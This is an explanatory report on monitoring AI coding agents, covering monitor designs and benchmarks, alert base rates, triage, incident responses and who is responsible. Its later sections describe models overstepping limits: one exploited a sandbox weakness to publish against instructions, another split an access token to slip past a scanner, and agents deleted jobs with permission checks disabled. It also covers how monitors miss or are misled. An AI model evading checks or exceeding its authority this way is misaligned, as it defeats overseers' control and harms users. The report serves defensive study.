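The researchers compared ProvenanceGuard with a check in which they asked a model, in a single prompt, whether the action was misaligned with the request. The table gives averages over 11 models.

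| What the researchers measured | Single prompt | ProvenanceGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Missed, of 148 misaligned traces from Agent-SafetyBench | 44.3% | 2.1% |
| Missed, of 62 misaligned traces from WorkBench | 32.4% | 18.7% |
| Stopped, of 34 proper traces from Agent-SafetyBench | 10.9% | 14.5% |
| Stopped, of 326 successful traces from WorkBench | 31.2% | 13.0% |

The Agent-SafetyBench traces mostly involve underspecified requests, which the third check targets. The gain on WorkBench was smaller and depended on the model. With GPT-5, ProvenanceGuard missed more of the misaligned WorkBench traces than the single prompt did (7.4% against 2.3%), but it stopped far fewer of the successful ones (13.2% against 45.2%).

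These traces averaged only about two steps, while a coding agent can make hundreds of tool calls. ProvenanceGuard also relies on the agent's own plan to identify the current step, so an action that fits a bad plan can pass. The benchmarks did not include the agents' plans, so the researchers had GPT-5 infer them from the agents' actions. This probably made the first check easier to pass, because a plan inferred from an action tends to fit it.

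She and colleagues exempt newly written text and code from the second check, since an agent is supposed to compose these itself. This creates a further problem for coding, because an edit that changes one charge to two is newly written code and so would be exempt. Many shell commands might be exempt for the same reason.

If the agent passed the live key directly to a payment tool, the second check would probably accept it, because the key came from the search that found payments.env and ProvenanceGuard counts earlier results as evidence. ProvenanceGuard can trace where the key came from, but it can't determine whether the agent had permission to use it. A company could add a list of sources that never count as authorisation, such as credentials files and web pages, but the study did not test this.

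### Matching actions to phases of work

Bug repairs usually follow similar steps. *Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) describes LivePlan, a monitor that assigns an agent's actions to four phases: navigating the code, reproducing the fault, patching it and validating the patch. Before each action runs, LivePlan checks the sequence so far against fixed rules.

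Some rules block the action, for instance if the agent tries to patch code before locating the fault, submits a patch without validating it, or keeps repeating the same steps. Milder signs, such as more than seven steps in a row in one phase, only produce advice. A language model may write the advice, but it doesn't decide whether there is a problem, so it can't invent one. The researchers consider invented problems a risk when the same model both judges and advises.

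LivePlan helped agents repair more of the real software faults in SWE-bench Pro. On the Python tasks, the share repaired rose from 21.8% to 34.1% for DeepSeek-V3, from 13.2% to 28.4% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, and from 52.5% to about 58% for MiniMax-M2.5.

However, an agent can repair a bug successfully and still exceed its limits. It could go through all four phases in order by finding the retry code, reproducing the double charge, repairing it and then validating the repair with the live key. LivePlan's signals are also too common to serve as security alerts, because on average about 86% of the unmonitored sessions on SWE-bench Pro showed at least one of them.

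These rules can miss failed repairs. In *Cadence*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) ran LivePlan on 300 tasks from SWE-bench Lite, an easier set. The agent failed 152 of them, and LivePlan never intervened in 35 of those failures. In those 35, the agent had edited the wrong code, written faulty logic or repaired only part of the fault, and none of these mistakes has a fixed pattern of actions.

The Cadence monitor has a language model read the latest stretch of the session and the agent's next proposed action. The model either lets the action run and adds advice, or discards it and makes the agent try again. The first inspection comes after five steps. Each time the model lets an action run, the gap to the next inspection grows by two steps, up to a maximum of 20. When it discards an action, the gap returns to five steps.

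Gemini 2.5 Flash, running in the mini-swe-agent scaffold, repaired 17.0% of faults without a monitor, 26.7% with LivePlan and 42.3% with Cadence. In another scaffold, Moatless, it repaired 24.0%, 35.3% and 39.7%, and Cadence's lead over LivePlan there could be due to chance. The monitoring model in these tests was GPT-5.2, so part of the gain probably came from a more capable model helping with the repair. Cadence added only 4.7 percentage points when the agent was GPT-5-mini, which repaired 48.3% of the faults alone.

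A company could add a question about authority to Cadence's prompt, which currently covers only whether the agent is making progress or about to make things worse. The inspection schedule would still be a problem, because Cadence inspects a session least often when the work is going smoothly, and an agent that competently exceeds its authority may appear to be doing well. A live charge takes a single action, which could fall between inspections. To check authority, the monitor should inspect every action that touches credentials or live systems, however well the session is going.

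### Reading the whole session or the finished change

A monitor can detect some deviations only by connecting an action with something the user wrote much earlier. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that cleans up at the end of a session and deletes saved data the user had required it to keep. A model that reads the whole session could notice the conflict, but it needs a log with the full text of the requests, commands and results. It should cite the passages behind each finding so that a person can check them quickly.

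AgentMonBench is a benchmark for monitors of coding agents. One part, FeedbackTrace, uses 100 real coding sessions in which the user objected to one of the agent's decisions. The monitor reads the session up to the objection and must identify the decision the user should have checked. Two other language models graded the answers of eight monitors from 0 to 1, and the monitors' average scores ranged from 0.26 to 0.51.

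Longer sessions were harder for the monitors. Averaged over three of them, 67% of answers cited at least one correct piece of evidence for the shortest third of sessions, compared with 42% for the longest third.

A monitor can instead ignore the session and compare the finished code with the written requirements. It finds the code that implements each requirement, then reports any difference and any important behaviour that the requirements do not mention. A person decides whether these matter. AgentMonBench tests this in two ways:

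- In SilentSwap, the researchers changed five behaviours in each project so that the code no longer matched its documentation but still passed the existing tests. For instance, a program that should accept only exact answers might now accept similar ones.
- In SpecGAP, they left the code alone and deleted several requirements from the documentation, and the monitor had to find the behaviours that were no longer specified.

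Kimi K3 scored 0.69 out of 1 for explaining the changes in SilentSwap, compared with 0.60 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.22 for Claude Sonnet 5.

These scores do not show how often a monitor raises a false alarm, so Sun and colleagues also tested three models on cases that should not be flagged. For each part of the benchmark, they used 50 cases that contained a decision worth reporting and 50 that did not. Each cell in the table gives the percentage of cases with such a decision that the monitor flagged, followed by the percentage of cases without one that it flagged. "Organised" means that a program had first grouped related evidence, for example by placing each request in a session with the actions and replies that followed.

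| Monitor | Input | Whole session (FeedbackTrace) | Changed behaviour (SilentSwap) | Unspecified behaviour (SpecGAP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Plain | 90 / 88 | 84 / 52 | 64 / 28 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Organised | 94 / 84 | 86 / 58 | 76 / 22 |
| Kimi K3 | Plain | 50 / 40 | 86 / 38 | 76 / 22 |
| Kimi K3 | Organised | 58 / 30 | 88 / 22 | 84 / 20 |
| GLM-5.3 | Plain | 46 / 36 | 72 / 24 | 70 / 24 |
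| GLM-5.3 | Organised | 54 / 16 | 76 / 12 | 80 / 16 |

On whole sessions with plain input, GPT-5.6 Luna flagged nearly everything, so its 90% is not very informative. GLM-5.3 with organised input was much more selective but missed almost half of the decisions. With only 50 cases in each group, differences of a few points are not meaningful, but all three models did better on finished code than on sessions.

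More detailed logs would not have prevented the failures on sessions. The researchers examined the answers in which these three monitors missed the right decision despite organised input. The necessary evidence was in the input every time, but the models did not identify it as important. The benchmark may also be easier than real monitoring in one respect, because it includes only decisions that a user noticed and objected to, while a company would most want to find the ones that nobody noticed.

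If a document says customers should pay only once, comparing the finished change with the requirements can expose an edited test, or retry code that passes the test but charges customers twice when the connection drops. The request "Fix the failing payment retry test" does not give enough detail to support either finding on its own. The comparison also cannot show how the agent reached its result. A repair that the agent tested with the live key may be identical to one it tested properly, so the company still needs to check the session.

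### Whether a monitor should read the agent's reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning before they act. This text is separate from the messages the user sees and from the reasons EPISTEME requires. A monitor with access to this reasoning may be able to identify why the agent chose an action.

Reading the agent's reasoning can help mainly to distinguish overreach from a mistake. A line such as "this key is live, but the test has to pass" is good evidence of overreach, while "this must be the test key" probably indicates a mistake. According to Bobadilla and colleagues, an earlier study of coding agents found that a monitor that read the reasoning detected cheating far better than one that read only the actions. That monitor was a weaker model than the agent it was checking, which is encouraging for companies that want a cheap monitor. Their own results also favour relying on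 stated reasons over observed effects, since the stated reasons exposed 44 cheating runs and the observed effects contradicted only three.

The argument against letting a monitor read an agent's reasoning is that the reasoning may be wrong or incomplete. Bobadilla and colleagues cite 2023 research in which models' written reasoning misrepresented why they had given an answer. A bad argument can also mislead a monitor. Claude Code's automatic reviewer, for example, caught less overreach when it also read the agent's messages and tool results. Those messages were not private reasoning, but a plausible excuse could mislead a monitor in either.

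Companies may not be able to monitor an agent's hidden reasoning, since neither the input to Codex's reviewer nor Claude Code's exported records include it. Reasoning can also be more useful for monitoring in one model than in the next. OpenAI said in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is less monitorable than before. A company whose monitor relied on reasoning could lose some of its protection by upgrading the model.

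Actions are harder to fake, particularly when the operating system or a network proxy records them. But an accurate record of an action can still leave its purpose unclear, as with the disabled line in the test file.

A sensible compromise is to use two monitors. The first would check the agent's actions against the request and the company's rules, without seeing any explanation from the agent. The second would also read the agent's reasoning where it is available, and could add a flag but not cancel one. This would produce more false alarms than a single monitor, but a persuasive excuse could not clear a forbidden action. In the payment case, the first monitor would flag the live key whatever the agent had written. The reasoning would then help the company decide whether to label its keys more clearly or prevent the agent from accessing them.

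## What an alert is worth, and what the organisation does with it

When a monitor flags the live key in the payment case, security staff see that alert among all the others from that day. If real problems are rare, most of those alerts are false, even when the monitor is accurate.

### Why most alerts are false

Suppose a company runs 10,000 agent sessions a day and one of them contains a real problem. Its monitor flags 90% of problem sessions and 1% of harmless ones. On an average day it therefore raises 0.9 true alerts and about 100 false ones. The general formula is:

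share of alerts that are true = (p × t) / (p × t + (1 − p) × f)

Here p is the base rate (the share of sessions with a real problem), t is the share of problems the monitor flags, and f is the share of harmless sessions it flags. The result is that only 0.9% of alerts point to a real problem.

Even if the monitor caught every problem, the share of alerts that are true would barely rise and would still be just under 1%. A larger increase requires fewer false alerts. For half of the alerts to be true, the monitor could wrongly flag only about 0.009% of harmless sessions, less than a hundredth of its present rate.

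The company can also raise the base rate by monitoring only the sessions where problems are more likely. If only 200 sessions a day touch credentials or live systems, and the problem is among them, the same monitor raises two false alerts instead of 100, and 31% of its alerts are true. But it no longer examines the other 9,800 sessions.

The hypothetical 1% is realistic. In an April 2026 risk update on its model Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic reported that its main monitor for internal coding agents flagged about 1% of the traffic it read, although that is a share of exchanges with the model, not of whole sessions.

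How many alerts are false also depends on what the company counts as a problem. Google DeepMind analysed one million coding tasks and found that most flagged issues came from overzealous agents, not malicious intent, according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind treats its own AI agents like rogue employees*. A team looking only for sabotage would dismiss those alerts as false, but a payment company would want to know about many of them, so its base rate of real problems would be higher than one in 10,000.

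### Combining two signals

Suppose the company has one monitor that flags actions that are unusual compared with past sessions and another that flags actions that don't match the task. Both have the error rates above, and the company alerts its staff only when both flag a session. If their errors are independent, together they flag 81% of problems and 0.01% of harmless sessions. That produces an average of 0.81 true alerts and one false alert a day, so 45% of alerts are true.

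In practice the two monitors' errors overlap. The table shows what happens as the second monitor wrongly flags more of the harmless sessions the first has flagged, assuming together they still catch 81% of problems.

| Overlap in false alerts | False alerts a day | Share of alerts that are true |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (independent) | 1 | 45% |
| 10% | 10 | 7.5% |
| 30% | 30 | 2.6% |

The two monitors' alerts are likely to overlap when both monitors lack the same fact. If the company orders one small charge on the live system and the engineer hears of it by phone, the charge is unusual and nothing in the prompt supports it. Both monitors would flag it because neither has a record of the order. Two monitors that run on the same language model may also misread the same log in the same way.

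Requiring both signals would also make the company discard the task monitor's alert about an edit to the test's expected number of charges, because the baseline monitor would not flag that edit. It is better to use agreement between the monitors to decide what staff read first, and to sample sessions that only one of them flagged.

### Checking before, during or after

An alert is worth more if it arrives while someone can still prevent harm.

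| When the check runs | Delay to the work | Cost | Harm it can still prevent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before an action | Every checked action waits | A judgement for each action | All of it |
| During a session | None until the monitor pauses the session | Repeated readings of a growing record | Later steps, but not those already taken |
| Afterwards | None | One reading, or a sample | Lasting effects that someone can reverse, and repeats elsewhere |

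Checking every tool call before it runs adds ten minutes to a 300-call session if each check takes two seconds. False alarms are also more disruptive before an action than after it. A check that wrongly blocks 1% of harmless calls would interrupt such a session about three times, whereas a wrong flag the next morning wouldn't interrupt it at all. Checks before an action are therefore best kept for actions that are hard to undo.

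A live charge is partly reversible because the company can refund it, but a leak of customer data can't be reversed. Anthropic's risk update calls monitoring after the fact "an unsuitable mitigation" for unrecoverable actions.

When Anthropic tested models for hacking ability, it relied largely on the configuration of its test environments, and some models reached real computer systems. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it then built a classifier for its internal tests that detects attempts to escape. The classifier blocks the tool call before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. That is a sensible response to an attempted escape, but it would be too drastic for an agent that opens an unfamiliar file during a repair.

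Later checks can use more evidence. The opening steps of the payment repair don't show whether the agent will report its work honestly, but a monitor that reads the finished session can compare the report with the results.

### Estimating what the monitor missed

The company in the example cannot measure the 90% detection rate directly because it does not know how many problems occurred. It can estimate the rate in three imperfect ways.

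Employee reports are easy to collect and come from people who know what they asked the agent to do. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic says its staff routinely report surprising behaviour through feedback buttons and internal channels, especially in the first days of a new model. Employees report faults that they notice and are willing to mention, so their reports contain little about faults that are hard to notice or cases in which the employee was to blame.

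A random sample of unflagged sessions avoids that bias but will usually miss rare problems. Over ten days, the example monitor leaves roughly 99,000 sessions unflagged, and one of them contains a problem. Staff who read 100 unflagged sessions a day would take nearly three years, on average, to find a missed problem. Random reading works well for estimating how often common faults occur, such as false claims that a test passed. To find rare ones, the company has to sample more heavily where the damage could be greatest.

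In a planted test, the company inserts sessions with known problems and counts how many reach a person. Anthropic planted five transcripts in one day's traffic, and the filter behind its monitor forwarded four. With five cases, the filter's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 28% to 99%. The test also covers only problems its designers thought of.

Planted tests should cover the whole chain, from the monitor to the person who reviews its alerts. Anthropic's February monitor caught 91% of 187 synthetic attacks, but the company had not tested the filter that came after it. By April, Mythos Preview had twice accidentally deleted large numbers of computing jobs. The monitor flagged both incidents, but the alerts never reached a researcher, probably because the filter focused on more dangerous behaviour. Anthropic also says it regularly changes the filter without measuring how many more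 real problems it then misses.

Regularly planting test requests also reveals when a monitor has stopped working. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a setting that switched off the blocking of dangerous requests on a platform for contractors and, with it, the record of flags. The chats did not involve coding agents, but the same fault could affect any monitor. Staff who saw no alerts might have concluded that nothing was wrong, but one planted request a day would have shown them that flags were not being recorded.

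If two sources find problems independently, their overlap gives a rough estimate of the total, a method ecologists use to count animals. Suppose the monitor finds 12 problems in a year, employees report 10, and 6 appear in both lists. The monitor found 6 of the 10 problems that employees reported. If it finds the same share of all problems, there were about 12 / 0.6 = 20. The two lists contain 16 different problems, so nobody found about four. The real total is probably higher, because conspicuous problems tend to appear in both lists.

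A later search of old records can miss cases too. Anthropic had agents search about 141,000 test transcripts in which Claude might have reached the internet, and reported three incidents in July 2026. In August, the company found a set of transcripts that the search had overlooked, which contained a fourth incident, from January. The blogger Zvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, objects that Anthropic bases part of its reassurance on its monitoring being able to reveal serious misbehaviour, yet it found these incidents only after events at OpenAI prompted it to look. The objection is strong for tests, where monitoring was thin, and weaker for everyday coding work, which Anthropic monitored much more closely.

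### From an alert to a decision

Someone then has to sort the alerts, which security staff call triage. At ten minutes each, 100 false alerts a day take almost 17 hours to check, or about the full-time work of two people. For that effort, staff find an average of slightly less than one real problem a day.

OpenAI's May 2026 account describes giving part of this work to an AI agent, which reads Codex logs after a security alert. The security team uses the agent's analysis to decide whether the activity was expected, a benign mistake or something that warrants escalation.

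In the payment case, the security software might report an attempted connection to the live payment system. If the engineer supplied an approved key and asked for one charge, this is expected behaviour. If the agent picked up the key thinking it was for testing, this is a benign mistake, though someone still has to replace the key. If the agent noted that the key was live and used it anyway, the session should be escalated.

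OpenAI's account gives no error rates, so a company that copies the design would have to measure them itself, for example by having people judge a sample of alerts without seeing the agent's analysis.

Anthropic's filter, for example, removes 95% of the monitor's flags and kept four of the five planted cases. If a filter removed 95% of the false alerts in the invented company and kept 80% of the true ones, staff would receive about five false alerts and 0.72 true ones a day, so one alert in eight would be true. Staff could manage that load, but the share of problems that reach a person would fall from 90% to 72%.

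Hostile text in the logs could mislead a triage agent, just as it can mislead an automatic reviewer, so the triage agent should not be able to delete an alert.

People also dismiss alerts wrongly. When Anthropic's monitors flagged faulty training environments, reviewers sometimes dismissed the flags as false positives, which kept the environments in use for longer. A team can also make a correct observation and not pass it on. According to OpenAI's own report, cited in a letter from Rep. Casar's office to Anthropic, an internal team saw agents communicating without authorisation in late May 2026, but nobody escalated it as significant. A company can reduce this risk by writing down which findings staff must pass on, even if they think they know the explanation.

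### Five responses

*Asking the employee* takes the least effort of any response and is often enough. But if security staff suspect the employee, they should secure the logs before asking, including the transcripts on the employee's own machine.

*Stopping the session* prevents further steps but can leave a database half changed, so pausing it is usually better than ending it abruptly, unless harm is continuing.

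*Withdrawing a credential* goes further than ending the session, because anyone with a copy of the key can still use it afterwards. A token issued for one session is easy to withdraw. But if ten services share the live key, replacing it interrupts all of them, so staff may hesitate for too long.

*Changing the policy* protects other sessions. In the payment case, the company could make payments.env unreadable to agents. If the alert was false, the company may need to change the monitor's policy instead.

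*Suspending the agent* for everyone is justified when the fault lies in a model version or a scaffold and could recur in any session. Suspension stops a lot of harmless work, so the company should decide beforehand who may order it at night and which older version employees can use in the meantime.

The right combination depends on what the investigation finds.

| Finding in the payment case | Immediate response | Lasting change |
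|---|---|---|
| The company had approved the charge | Close the alert | Record such approvals where the monitor can read them |
| The agent mistook the live key for a test key | Refund the charge, replace the key | Keep live keys off engineers' machines |
| The agent knew the key was live | Stop the session, replace the key | Test whether this model version does it repeatedly |
| A package's documentation contained planted instructions | Stop the session, withdraw every credential it could reach | Ban the package and search for other sessions that read it |
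| The engineer ordered it against the rules | Secure the logs, withdraw the engineer's access to the key | Apply the company's staff procedures |

Anthropic describes a similar practice. When it investigates an action, it expects to reverse the effects, search for similar actions, and add security measures or monitoring to prevent a repeat. It puts less effort into failures that are rare and have no clear path to a major incident. It has not evaluated how well these investigations work, and it warns that they may miss subtle misbehaviour when there is no unambiguous evidence.

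### A model that OpenAI withdrew from internal use

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, published on 20 July 2026, describes an agent that was suspended and later restored. The model was built to work alone for very long periods and had disproved a conjecture in geometry. OpenAI had given it to a limited number of staff, under monitoring.

In one incident, the model worked on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. It had been told to post its results only to Slack, OpenAI's internal chat, but it followed the contest's instructions instead, which were to open a pull request on GitHub. Where earlier models had given up, it spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox and then published the result. OpenAI quickly closed the pull request, but other participants had already seen the method and used it in their own entries.

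In another incident, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem. A scanner blocked the command because it contained an access token. The model then split the token into two pieces and rejoined them when the program ran, so the scanner never detected the whole token. It wrote, in both its comments to the user and its reasoning, that it was doing this to get past the scanner. OpenAI concluded that a monitor has to assess what outcome a sequence of actions is working toward, as well as whether each action is allowed.

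OpenAI paused access. It turned the incidents into new tests and trained the model to remember its instructions over long sessions, which earlier versions did poorly. It also added a monitor that reviews the full sequence of actions so far and can pause the session and alert the user. The user can then inspect the actions and resume the session if the alarm was false.

To test the monitor, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught "considerably more" of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged all the missed ones low in severity. It then restored limited access and saw no serious circumvention of the safeguards over the next several weeks.

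This is good evidence that limited release with monitoring can reveal faults that earlier tests did not, but much weaker evidence about the monitor itself. OpenAI gives no detection rate or false-alarm rate. Replayed sessions can also vary, so the model may have misbehaved less in some replays for reasons unrelated to the safeguards. OpenAI also graded the severity itself. One of the low-severity cases was a command to end every process the model was permitted to end on a shared machine, which did no harm because it timed out. A stricter judge might have graded the command by what it would have done if it had finished.

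Letting the user resume the session works well when the alarm is false and the user knows why. It offers little protection if the user wanted the forbidden action, or has resumed so many sessions that they no longer check the alerts. OpenAI says its first version was deliberately conservative and that it has since reduced unnecessary interruptions, which should make users less likely to stop checking. A payment company could let engineers resume ordinary sessions but require a second person's approval when the agent is about to access the live system.

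### How much of their own use the laboratories monitor

However accurate a monitor is, it can flag only the sessions it covers. Anthropic has published the most detail about coverage. For more than 90% of its employees, its monitor ran on at least 10% of their code edits and shell commands in February 2026. It flagged about 10,000 of these a week. After filtering, a researcher read summaries and about 20 full transcripts.

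By April, Anthropic was sampling 25% of the exchanges in which its most common coding scaffolds took an action, but only 0.2% of other internal traffic that showed signs of tool use. Researchers read about 50 sessions a week. If the sampling is random, the monitor has a 94% chance of checking at least one action in a ten-action session at the higher rate, and a 2% chance at the lower one. Each sample includes the earlier part of the session, so it can reveal a fault from several steps before, but the monitor can still miss a harmful action near the end.

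Some sessions had no monitoring. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's summary of the company's report, describes one. An employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources, and Anthropic did not log that employee's AI use. Following old instructions, the agent started subagents with permission checks switched off, and one subagent deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic found out because the jobs were missing. It believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but it has no record to confirm this.

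Anthropic has since added controls that would very likely have stopped the subagents from skipping the checks. On 31 August it announced that it had extended monitoring to most other internal use of its frontier agents and was building controls to keep employees from accidentally running agents with weaker safeguards.

In June 2026, Google DeepMind published a plan that treats its agents as potential insider threats (Axios, *Google DeepMind prepares for rogue AI agents*, 2026). The plan sorts threats into loss of control, sabotage of work, and direct harm such as destroying critical assets (Fortune, *Google DeepMind unveils plan to protect itself*, 2026). Because it is a plan for what to monitor, it doesn't show how well the monitors work.

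Outside checks are rare. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. It agreed that the risk of a catastrophe was very low, but found several of the supporting claims weak without more analysis. This work is aimed at catastrophes, so an employer that worries mainly about live charges and leaked customer data needs to set its filters differently. Otherwise it may discard the alerts it most needs, as happened with the deleted jobs.

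### Who answers for what an agent did

After the AWS interruption, Amazon blamed the engineer's misconfigured access, not the agent. Both can be part of the explanation, but a company cannot discipline an agent or recover money from it, so the company has to decide which people are responsible for what.

The simplest rule holds the employee who started the session responsible for everything in it. This gives employees a reason to write careful requests and check the results. The rule is fair to an engineer who told the agent to use the live key, but not to one who approved an ordinary test command when the prompt didn't show that the test would load that key. It also discourages people from reporting incidents, and those reports are one of the company's few ways of learning what its monitor missed.

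A better rule assigns responsibility according to what each person could know and control. Employees are responsible for their requests, for approvals they could reasonably understand, and for breaking rules they knew. Managers are responsible for the access they grant and the pace they demand, because expecting ten repairs a day from each engineer limits how carefully anyone can read them.

The security team is responsible for the settings, which sessions the monitor covers, and what it does with alerts. If an administrator's change in a web console disabled the ban on reading payments.env, the engineer is not at fault. But if the company blames the team for every missed case, the team will lower the alert threshold and produce more false alerts than anyone can read. It is more reasonable to judge the team by whether it chose the threshold openly, tested it and followed its own procedure.

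The vendor is responsible for making its product work as documented. If a deny rule fails to block a command it is documented to block, the vendor is at fault, regardless of the contract's terms on compensation. The vendor is less responsible when the company never configured a rule, because the vendor cannot know that a particular key is live.

The law may divide the costs differently. In most legal systems, a customer who is wrongly charged can claim against the company, whichever employee or agent caused the error. Whether the company can recover anything from the vendor depends largely on their contract, and its claims against its own staff are often limited. German labour courts, for example, do not make employees pay for damage caused by only the slightest negligence. Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues, in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, discuss newer laws such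 as California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, but these concern the developers of frontier models and do not settle who is responsible inside a company that only uses an agent.

The deletion of jobs at Anthropic shows how hard it is to assign responsibility after an incident. The employee had set a broad task, somebody had left outdated instructions in place, and the company had allowed unlogged use on a sensitive cluster. Without a record, nobody could establish how much each contributed. A company can avoid some of this difficulty by naming an owner for every session, every shared instruction file and every exemption from monitoring. Automated jobs most need a named owner, because no employee is present when they start.
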